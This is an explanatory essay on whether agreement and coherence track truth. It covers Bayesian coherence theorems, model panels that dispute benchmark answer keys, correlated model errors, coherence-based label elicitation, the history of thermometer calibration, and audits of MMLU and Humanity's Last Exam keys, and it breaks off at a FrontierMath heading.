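People can often make a set of claims more coherent by adding to it, which is a difficulty for a coherentist who still hopes that a more coherent set is always more likely to be true. For example, "doctors consider this dose safe" and "a trial found that it damages the kidneys" seem to conflict. Adding "the trial used a faulty blood test" reconciles them, but the three claims cannot be more likely to be true together than the first two are.

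In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann compared sets with the same number of claims and the same initial chance of being entirely true, and assumed independent and equally reliable witnesses. They proved that even under these conditions, no measure of coherence always favours the set that is more likely to be true given the witnesses' reports.

An invented example shows why. Two sets contain three claims each, and a different witness vouches for each claim. Good and poor witnesses both vouch for 80% of true claims, but a good witness vouches for 20% of false claims and a poor one for 60%.

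| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chance that no claim is false | 10% | 10% |
| Initial chance that one is false | 30% | 10% |
| Initial chance that two are false | 0% | 80% |
| Initial chance that all three are false | 60% | 0% |
| **Chance that all are true after good witnesses vouch for them** | **54%** | **57%** |
| **Chance that all are true after poor witnesses vouch for them** | **17%** | **16%** |

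Set B is more likely to be true than set A when the witnesses are good, and less likely when they are poor. The coherence of each set is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how the set's claims relate to one another. Any measure of coherence must therefore rank the two sets the same way both times, and one of those rankings will be wrong.

Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005). He also stressed that agreement between witnesses makes a claim more probable only if they are at least partly independent and each has some credibility alone. The theorems rule out a guarantee that a more coherent set is more probable, but coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb. In computer simulations, Staffan Angere (2008) found that several coherence measures give the more probable set the higher score more often than not.

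### Twelve models against an answer key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested how far models can be trusted when they all disagree with an answer key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering academic subjects. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and the key had a different one.

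Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an answer that neither the key nor the models had given. In one dispute, the question was what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right, because the purchase adds to domestic spending exactly what it takes from net exports.

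More than half of the 63 findings have independent support, because experts working on MMLU-Redux, an earlier review of the benchmark, had already corrected the keys in 34 of them. Yue and Vance found the other 29 errors among the remaining 35 disputes and left six unresolved. Even if the key is right in all six, the models were right in 63 of the 69 disputes, or 91%. This is far better than the 66% for three independent judges above, mainly because these models are right much more than 80% of the time.

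But relying on unanimity would have missed many of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34 of those keys. On the other 51 (60%), the models either gave different answers or all gave the key's wrong answer.

The questions on which the models disagree matter most for comparing them, because a wrong key there raises some models' scores and lowers others'. When all twelve give the same answer, correcting the key changes all their scores by the same amount. Searching for questions where all the models contradict the key therefore corrects the level of the scores but misses errors that could change the ranking.

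*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) is stricter. It recommends reviewing a label when all runs agree on a different answer, but does not count that agreement as evidence that the label is wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, seven runs agreed on an answer that differed from the key on two questions. The researchers checked one of these by hand and found independent support for an error in the key. Of two other questions they checked, one was ambiguous and one listed the same wrong option twice. They are right that flagged questions should not all be counted as key errors. But on MMLU, unanimous disagreement with the key was strong evidence of an error, though not proof in any particular case.

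### A medical audit by another model

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, made a similar comparison on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. On 107 of the questions, none of the twelve models, which came from six providers, chose the answer in the key. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same answer. If each model had picked at random among the other options, that would have happened on only about 20. The models therefore had some common reason for their choice. The key could be wrong, or the models could have learned the same mistake.

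Nananukul and Kejriwal noticed three recurring patterns. Some questions had garbled answer options. In others, the most natural reading led to the models' answer. The rest asked whether a study's abstract supported a claim, and the answer depended on whether a qualified finding counted as "yes" or "maybe".

They then asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the answer keys. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%), and for 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 questions left the order of the twelve models unchanged, though only the 60 could have changed it, because every model had missed the other 65.

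No clinician reviewed these verdicts, so the audit is much weaker evidence than the MMLU study. Claude Opus 5.5 was probably trained on many of the same medical texts as the models it was checking. If those texts contain an outdated dose, it would agree with the models and reject a correct answer key, so its verdict would only add a thirteenth model's answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore describe the 107 questions as needing review, not as confirmed errors.

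### How often models share their mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

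Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claims. They call it a *false agreement* when both accept a false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

rate of false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

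The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both models accept 4% of false claims. If the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces the share to 6.8%.

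This explains why pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement in their experiments, which covered 15 open-weight models and five datasets. Evaluators often use such pairs in the hope that the models will make different mistakes. When the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activations, pairing across families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The fact that two models come from different developers is therefore weak evidence that their judgements are independent. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

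Biased models can still form a good panel if their biases differ. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves that a consensus goes wrong only where at least half the voters share an error. If three doctors are each ignorant of a different drug, two of them will outvote the third's mistake, but voting won't correct an error that all three learned from the same outdated guideline.

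Counting votes cannot show which kind of panel one has. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when models base their outputs on the same representation of an item, no statistic of those outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one. For example, suppose every model's only information about a drug comes from texts that call a certain dose safe. If the dose were actually harmful, the texts would be the same, and so would the votes. Some statistical methods estimate raters' error rates from their pattern of agreement, but they assume that the raters err independently once the true answer is fixed, which the outputs cannot confirm.

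### Training on labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used coherence to produce labels for training. They started with a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, and a set of unlabelled claims. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of true/false labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

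*Mutual predictability* measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. Labels that follow a single idea, such as "this solution is mathematically correct", are easy to predict from one another. Giving every claim the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the method penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as true.

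The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help it escape a poor start, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

The researchers then trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on other labels.

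| Task | Accuracy with coherence-based labels | Accuracy with comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

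On the blog task, people's labels were perfectly consistent but only about 60% accurate, so consistency can't explain the method's success. The method probably succeeded because of what the model had already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports this explanation with a theorem that such self-improvement works when the pretrained model already approximates well the process that generated the data. In Haack's crossword analogy, the clues would be the text the model learned from.

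Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method was bound to fail. They preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in how the model judged poems favoured mentions of the sun. Labels can be perfectly consistent with one another while reflecting a standard the evaluator did not intend.

### Later criticism of coherence-based labels

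Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods on data in which something other than truth stands out. One dataset contained public statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. In another test, the researchers added to mathematics problems a character who endorsed one of two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation, which is less noticeable, usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

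The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics, although the opinions had no correct label. None of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tried was reliable across the tests, even though some had learned from correct labels on easier tasks.

Some of the methods also have the problem of the reversed quiz key. They search without labels for a pattern in the model's internal activations that separates claims from their opposites, but the pattern does not show which side is true. The researchers chose the side that scored better against known labels, so they still needed labels to interpret the result.

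This evidence counts only indirectly against Internal Coherence Maximization, because Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that takes less compute. The model labels examples, then labels them again with its earlier labels in the prompt. In earlier experiments, the two methods produced labels of similar accuracy. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) warns that simple methods of this sort may fail when people consistently hold a prominent false belief. The outdated painkiller guideline would be such a belief.

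Researchers found all these failures by comparing the results with correct labels. Wen and colleagues want to use their method on tasks that people cannot judge, where those labels would not exist. Researchers then could not tell from a model's outputs whether it had learned to sort claims by truth or by politics.

### What separates truth from shared error

Contradictions are the easiest sign of shared error to find. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error, and an evaluator can tell this without knowing which claim is true. But if both models accept only the false claim, neither contradicts itself, so the check misses the error. In an example from the paper, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of these they also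 accept the true one, so the check exposes 6 shared errors and misses 4. It exposes fewer in models that have learned to answer opposite claims consistently.

Confidence is a weaker sign. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activations to pick out false agreements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kinds of data it had trained on, but at most 0.66 on new datasets.

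An evaluator can learn more by changing something that should make no difference. If the models' shared verdict changes when a character in the prompt endorses the other solution, the verdict was not tracking correctness. The evaluator can also make a change that should alter the verdict, such as halving the dose in a medical answer, as with the doctors' labels. A panel that passes both kinds of test can still share a false belief about which doses are safe.

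The best evidence is a reason that someone can check without counting votes. For the import question in MMLU, that reason is the rule for calculating GDP. Some other errors in MMLU can be checked against the original source. According to *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), some keys list option C where the source gives B. A person who looks up the source can see that the key is wrong and how it came to be wrong, even if every model had chosen C.

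Where no such reason is available, an evaluator can take a random sample of the answers that the models agree on and have people check them without seeing the models' verdicts. If they find no errors in 50 answers, the error rate among all the agreed answers is probably below about 6%. The sample has to include answers that match the key, because reviewing only disputed answers would miss the mistakes that the models and the key share. The checkers also need evidence that the models did not learn from, such as new trial results, or they may repeat the same mistakes.

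## How were reliable standards built when no standard existed?

A clinic can trace its thermometer through a chain of calibrations to a national standard, but the people who made the first thermometers had nothing to compare them with, not even a measured boiling point for water. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, reconstructs how they managed. Physicists began with little more than their sense of touch and ended with a scale that is reliable to a small fraction of a degree, so the history matters for any reference that can't be checked against a better one.

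### From sensation to fixed points

People can feel that one thing is hotter than another, but their sensations conflict. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. By about 1600, investigators had *thermoscopes*, tubes without numbers in which a fluid rises as it gets warmer. The fluid settles at the same level wherever the user puts the thermoscope in the bowl, so she can conclude that the water has one temperature and that her sensations are wrong.

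The only reason to trust the thermoscope was that it usually matched what people felt, with the fluid rising near a fire and falling in snow. Chang calls the attitude behind this the *principle of respect*. A new standard has to agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but it may overrule it in particular cases. For example, caves feel cooler in summer than in winter but are actually warmer, as Alistair Isaac notes in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2019).

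A thermoscope only ranks temperatures. To put numbers on them, makers needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists early candidates including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water a person could bear to hold a still hand in. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman kept his own standard without reference to anyone else's.

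Boiling water looked more promising as a reference, but in 1776 even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on its boiling point, according to Granados Mateo in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. The Royal Society in London appointed a committee to investigate. Air pressure explained part of the difference. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, had also found that water could get much hotter than usual before boiling. He suspected that some of the bubbles in boiling water were only dissolved air, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out. The purified water reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. A later experimenter heated water to 200 °C without boiling it.

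Thermometer makers kept the boiling point of water usable as a fixed point by controlling the conditions of measurement. Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. In 1842 François Marcet confirmed that this worked. When his water boiled at over 105 °C, the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100 °C. Around 1880, John Aitken found that without dust in the air, steam can cool below its usual temperature without condensing. The steam point had therefore worked for a century partly because the air was unfiltered and contained dust.

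### The problem of nomic measurement

With two fixed points, a thermometer maker can mark 0 where the fluid stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in steam, then divide the space between into a hundred equal parts. These parts represent equal steps in temperature only if the fluid expands evenly. NYU's notes give Chang's figures for three thermometers made this way and exposed to the same temperatures.

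| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree at the ends of the scale because their makers set them to agree there. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, so at most one is right. To find out which fluid expands evenly, a physicist would have to compare each fluid's volume with the temperature, which requires a thermometer she already trusts.

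Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). It arises in four steps:

1. A scientist wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. She cannot observe X directly, so she infers it from something she can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of fluid.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X for each value of Y.
4. To test that law she would need values of both X and Y, but she has no values of X until she has the law.

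Philosophers call this kind of circle the *problem of coordination*. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, gives the example of mass. Physicists need a reliable way to measure mass to test a theory of mass, but they need a theory of mass to tell whether their method is reliable.

De Luc tried to test thermometers against known temperatures. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water would produce a temperature exactly halfway between them, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. In this mixture, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Settling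 this dispute by experiment would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

### Regnault's narrower question

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without first settling which fluid expands evenly. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when they differed in some detail of construction that should not affect the reading. This test of *comparability* requires no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time. If thermometers of one type give different readings in the same situation, at least one must be wrong.

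Regnault varied the glass of mercury thermometers and compared them with an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of trapped air.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees at the top of the range. Glass also expands when heated, by an amount that depends on the kind of glass, and this changes how far the mercury rises. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C.

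This test can rule out a type of thermometer but cannot prove that a type that passes is accurate. A hundred tubes with "20" painted on them would pass because they would always agree. They would fail the older tests, since they read the same in ice and in steam, so comparability is useful only for thermometers that already meet the earlier standards. Two types could also each pass the test and still disagree with each other. When Regnault compared his air thermometer with one containing a different gas, the readings were almost 3 degrees apart near 320 °C.

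Regnault was discrediting the mercury thermometer, but he still used one in the air thermometer he built to replace it. It measured the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes. The tubes held so little air that an error in that reading barely affected the result.

### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that was not just consistent but also defined without reference to any substance. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he pointed out that a rigorous standard based on the air thermometer requires choosing a particular gas at a particular pressure.

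Thomson found a standard for temperature in the theory of heat engines. An engine takes in heat from something hot, produces work, and releases heat to something cold. Sadi Carnot had argued that the efficiency of an ideal engine, one that could run backwards without loss, depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam or air. Thomson initially defined a degree as the drop in temperature over which one unit of heat produces a fixed amount of work. On this scale, 200 °C by the air thermometer became 180.4. Saslow (2020), in a history of thermodynamics, describes the scale as a logarithmic function of the temperature that an ideal gas would show.

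James Joule then convinced Thomson that engines turn some of the heat into work, whereas Carnot had thought that all of it passes through. In 1854 Thomson proposed a new definition, in which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Suppose an ideal engine running between steam and melting ice takes in 1,366 units of heat and gives out 1,000. The steam's temperature is then 1.366 times that of the ice. If the two are also 100 degrees apart, the ice must be at 100 / 0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero.

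Nobody can build such an engine, but the theory implied that a thermometer containing an ideal gas would show the same temperatures. Thomson and Joule therefore measured how far real gases depart from the ideal. They forced gases through a narrow opening, where an ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, and recorded how much the temperature of the real gases changed. From the results they calculated that an air thermometer set to agree at 0 and 100 °C is off by at most about 0.4 degrees up to 300 °C.

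Joule and Thomson had to measure these changes with ordinary thermometers, the instruments they wanted to correct. NYU's notes describe how Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier later turned this circularity into a method. They estimated the correction from air-thermometer readings, recalibrated the thermometer, and could then estimate the correction again. The method works because the correction is small. For air at the freezing point of water, it is about 0.12% of the absolute temperature, or a third of a degree, and it varies with the inverse cube of the temperature. If the temperature reading is wrong by 0.1%, the correction changes by only 0.3% of itself, or about a thousandth of a degree. A physicist still has to check that the corrections keep shrinking for every gas, and Joule and Thomson stopped after the first correction.

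### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this pattern *epistemic iteration*. Investigators accept a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original.

| New standard | What it relied on | What it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Thermoscope | Sensations of hot and cold | Hands that disagree about the same water |
| Numbered thermometer | Fixed points that thermoscopes had shown to be steady | The boiling point, which varies with pressure and dissolved air |
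| Air thermometer | Numbered scales, and a mercury thermometer inside the instrument | Mercury thermometers above 100 °C |
| Absolute scale | Readings from gas thermometers | The air thermometer, by up to 0.4 degrees |

Daniel Fahrenheit faced a small version of the problem when he tried to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel warmed or cooled the mixture unless the vessel started at the mixture's temperature, which he was trying to measure. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, and repeating the experiment with the vessel at the measured temperature.

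Suppose three litres of water at 80 °C and two litres at 30 °C would settle at 60 °C by themselves, and the vessel's starting temperature counts for a tenth of the final temperature. If the vessel starts at 55 °C, the mixture settles at 59.5 °C. Repeating the experiment with the vessel heated to the previous result gives 59.95 °C, then 59.995 °C, because only a tenth of the error carries over each time. Repetition doesn't remove the thermometer's own error, however. If the thermometer always reads 2 degrees high, the readings will approach 62 °C.

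According to NYU's notes, Chang counts a change as progress if it improves something that scientists generally value, such as consistency, scope or the ability to predict new phenomena. He uses these criteria rather than closeness to the truth because nobody can compare a temperature scale with temperature itself.

### Did physicists discover temperature or define it?

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations that measure it, a view called *operationalism* that he later modified. On this view, mercury and alcohol thermometers do not contradict each other, because each measures its own kind of temperature. This removes the problem of nomic measurement, but it also makes error impossible and leaves no reason to correct one thermometer by another. People would also need a new concept of temperature below mercury's freezing point.

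*Conventionalists* hold that people settle by agreement which fluid expands evenly. Ernst Mach thought there is no fact about this until people choose a standard fluid. Others recommended choosing the fluid that makes the laws of physics simplest. Some choices are plainly conventions, such as Celsius over Fahrenheit. But Regnault had experimental grounds for preferring air, and Tal objects that conventionalists neglect such experiments. Conventionalists also treat a change of standard as a sudden, arbitrary switch, although in practice standards improve gradually.

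*Realists* hold that temperature exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that the three thermometers in Chang's table cannot all be right at the halfway point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists can easily define accuracy as closeness to the real value, and can easily explain that different methods often give similar results because they respond to the same facts. They still have to explain how anyone could find out which thermometer is right.

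Eran Tal's *model-based* account focuses on how people draw conclusions from an instrument's readings. A thermometer gives an *indication*, such as the height of its mercury column. Inferring an *outcome* from that height, such as "The water is at 40 °C, give or take 0.2", requires a model of the thermometer, including how much its glass expands. To calibrate the thermometer, a scientist tests and adjusts this model until its outcomes fit the background theory and the outcomes of other instruments.

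Atomic clocks are Tal's best-known example. The definition of the second refers to caesium atoms at absolute zero, where nobody can run a clock, so physicists use a model to correct for the difference. World time is a weighted average of many clocks, and those that have stayed closest to earlier averages get the most weight. Tal concludes that the system's success is, first of all, knowledge about how the clocks behave, and that nobody can separate people's contribution to its stability from nature's.

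Isaac thinks they can be separated. He accepts that measurement runs in loops and depends on models, but argues that two features of successful measurement still reveal something independent of human interests. One is *convergence*. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, in very different ways. Jean Perrin used the random jiggling of tiny grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan used charged oil drops, for which the jiggling was only noise. The two methods relied on different theories but gave similar numbers.

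The other feature is *precision*. Biologists can always make a classification succeed by redrawing its boundaries, for example by counting birds as dinosaurs, but Regnault could not change the distance between 360.5 and 354. If repeated measurements move closer together on a scale whose distances were fixed beforehand, the thing measured must be stable enough for them to do so. Measurements of Avogadro's number went from two or three significant figures to more than nine by 2014. Isaac concludes that such values mark real "fixed points", whose distances from one another would stay the same even if the theory changed.

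His argument supports the existence of a stable feature better than it supports the number people attach to it. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which infers temperature from an electric current. He had checked it against an air thermometer. According to NYU's notes, he got −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers all read within half a degree of that. Mercury does have a fixed freezing point, but the modern value is −38.8 °C, so all seven instruments read more than a degree too low.

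### When every instrument shares an error

When physicists calibrate a new instrument against an old one, they treat the differences as errors to explain and remove. This makes sense only if both instruments measure the same quantity, which the calibration is partly supposed to establish. Tal calls this the common quantity assumption and holds that nobody can test it in isolation. *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* (Jalloh, 2024) argues against Tal that a group of instruments could therefore agree and still share a systematic error, just as a coherent set of beliefs can be false. The risk is greatest when a new instrument goes beyond the old one's range, where there are no old readings to contradict it.

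Jalloh's remedy is to compare dimensions, a check that does not depend on how any of the instruments work. The *dimensions* of a mechanical quantity are a combination of mass (M), length (L) and time (T). Two methods can measure the same quantity only if their results have the same dimensions. Pressure is force divided by area, so its dimensions are (M·L/T²) / L² = M/(L·T²). A column of mercury gives pressure as height × density × gravitational acceleration, or L × M/L³ × L/T², which is also M/(L·T²). A physicist who forgot the density would get L²/T² and know, without consulting another gauge, that she had not calculated a pressure.

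His main case is Bridgman's gauge for pressures beyond the range of earlier instruments. It measured pressure through the electrical resistance of metals, which usually falls as the pressure rises. But pressure also squeezes the apparatus, which affects the resistance separately, so Bridgman had to work out how compressible the materials were. He drew on a new model of how atoms hold together in a crystal. To support the model, he showed that the distance between atoms and the charge of the electron can be combined into a quantity with the dimensions of compressibility. Two arbitrary quantities would not usually combine in this way, so this was evidence for the model that did not come from the gauge.

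Jalloh acknowledges that matching dimensions are necessary but not sufficient. Energy and torque, for example, have the same dimensions but are different quantities. The check is much better at catching the wrong kind of quantity than the wrong amount. All of Pouillet's instruments would have passed it, because a thermometer that reads a degree too low is still measuring temperature. Jalloh adds that sciences without a system of dimensions need some other source of outside support.

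### When iteration improves a standard

Repeating a cycle of measurement and correction does not improve a standard by itself. If a thermometer always reads 2 degrees high, for example, repeating the measurement with it will not reveal the error. When iteration worked in thermometry, investigators had instruments that were at least partly independent of each other. Thermometers based on air pressure and on electric current can both be wrong, but seldom for the same reason. De Luc's test of thermometers, which used mixtures, lacked this independence because it relied on a theory of heat that nobody could check without a thermometer.

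Investigators also made predictions that could fail. If mercury thermometers were reliable, two made with different glass should have agreed, but Regnault found that they differed by 6.5 degrees. Redefining the degree would not have removed the difference, because both thermometers had the same fixed points.

Physicists could often trace an error to its cause. Once they knew that glass expands, they could measure the expansion and correct for it. When readings disagree for no known reason, people can tell that something is wrong but not which reading to change.

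### Does human judgement of text meet these conditions?

The hospital's doctors can often tell which of two answers is safer but not by how much, just as investigators with thermoscopes could tell which of two things was hotter but not measure the difference. Some benchmark makers revise labels in rounds, hoping to improve on such judgements.

Independent judges are available, but the hospital would have to look for them. Doctors who trained under the same guideline tend to make the same mistakes, so a pharmacologist who works from patients' kidney tests would be more likely to make different ones.

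Predictions that can fail are harder to get from ratings. Isaac does not count sorting into categories or ranking as measurement, which rules out "safe/unsafe" labels and ordinary ratings from 1 to 5. People can redraw such categories until they agree, much as the team that studied courtroom transcripts expected to raise agreement by labelling longer stretches of text. The hospital could instead predict that fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients who follow answers labelled "safe" will come to harm. That prediction can fail, but testing it requires tracking what happens to patients as well as judging text.

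Others can trace a rater's error when the rater gives reasons they can check. A doctor who approved the high painkiller dose can name the guideline she followed, and a colleague can find the trials that overturned it. The psychiatrists' disagreement about disclaimers also had a clear cause, but it was a difference in standards, so tracing it did not identify a label to correct.

Tal doubts that iteration can do for well-being questionnaires what it did for physical quantities, partly because ethical considerations affect what the questionnaires ought to measure. "Safe" has the same difficulty. Physicists made temperature precise by dropping part of what people mean by "hot". A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, and physicists trusted the thermometer over touch. If the hospital narrowed "safe" to "recommends no dose above the official maximum", its doctors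 would agree far more often and could correct one another by looking up the dose, but they would also have to pass an answer that tells a patient with crushing chest pain to lie down and rest.

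## How often are benchmark answer keys wrong, and how are they repaired?

Auditors of well-known benchmarks have found faults in about 5% to 42% of the questions. These percentages are hard to compare because auditors differ in which faults they count, such as a wrong answer in the key, two right options or ambiguous wording. Coding benchmarks grade with tests instead of stored answers, and the tests have faults too. An evaluator also needs to know whether the faults changed any model's score or rank, and whether the repaired key is better than the old one.

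### MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU-Redux, a review of MMLU that began in 2024, had experts re-examine 100 questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, though in virology 57% of the questions they checked were faulty. Correcting the errors changed models' scores and, in some subjects, their order. Yue and Vance's twelve models later exposed 29 wrong keys that the experts had missed.

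Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a harder benchmark, with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), a literature-search agent and independent specialists compared 321 answers with published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 29% of the answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation.

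One question was which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The answer in the key is oganesson, an element of which people have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that papers listing the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

The exam's makers then reviewed a subset of the biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between the two reviews may come from how each one counted disagreement.

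Hurried reviewing is one likely cause of the errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. How the makers selected questions probably contributed too. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors first tried each question on leading models, and the makers rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions.

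This filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. If the models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly and never match a wrong key, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain. The error rate rises from 5% to 21% before any expert sees the questions. After the release, Scale AI offered rewards to people who reported major errors.

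FutureHouse's 29% concerns the answers and does not measure how far off any model's score was. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this error for the whole exam. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted the questions repeatedly, and in-house experts made the decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections for faulty questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. They revised 1,143 questions and marked the other 689 as uncertain.

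Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect grading. The paper's results allow an estimate of the share of questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those questions and 10.0 points on the full text-only set. If all of its gain came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the set. The results for four of the other six models imply the same share.

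All seven models scored 7.8 to 11.5 points higher on the repaired exam. Their ranking stayed the same, except that two models were no longer tied. But on the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

### FrontierMath

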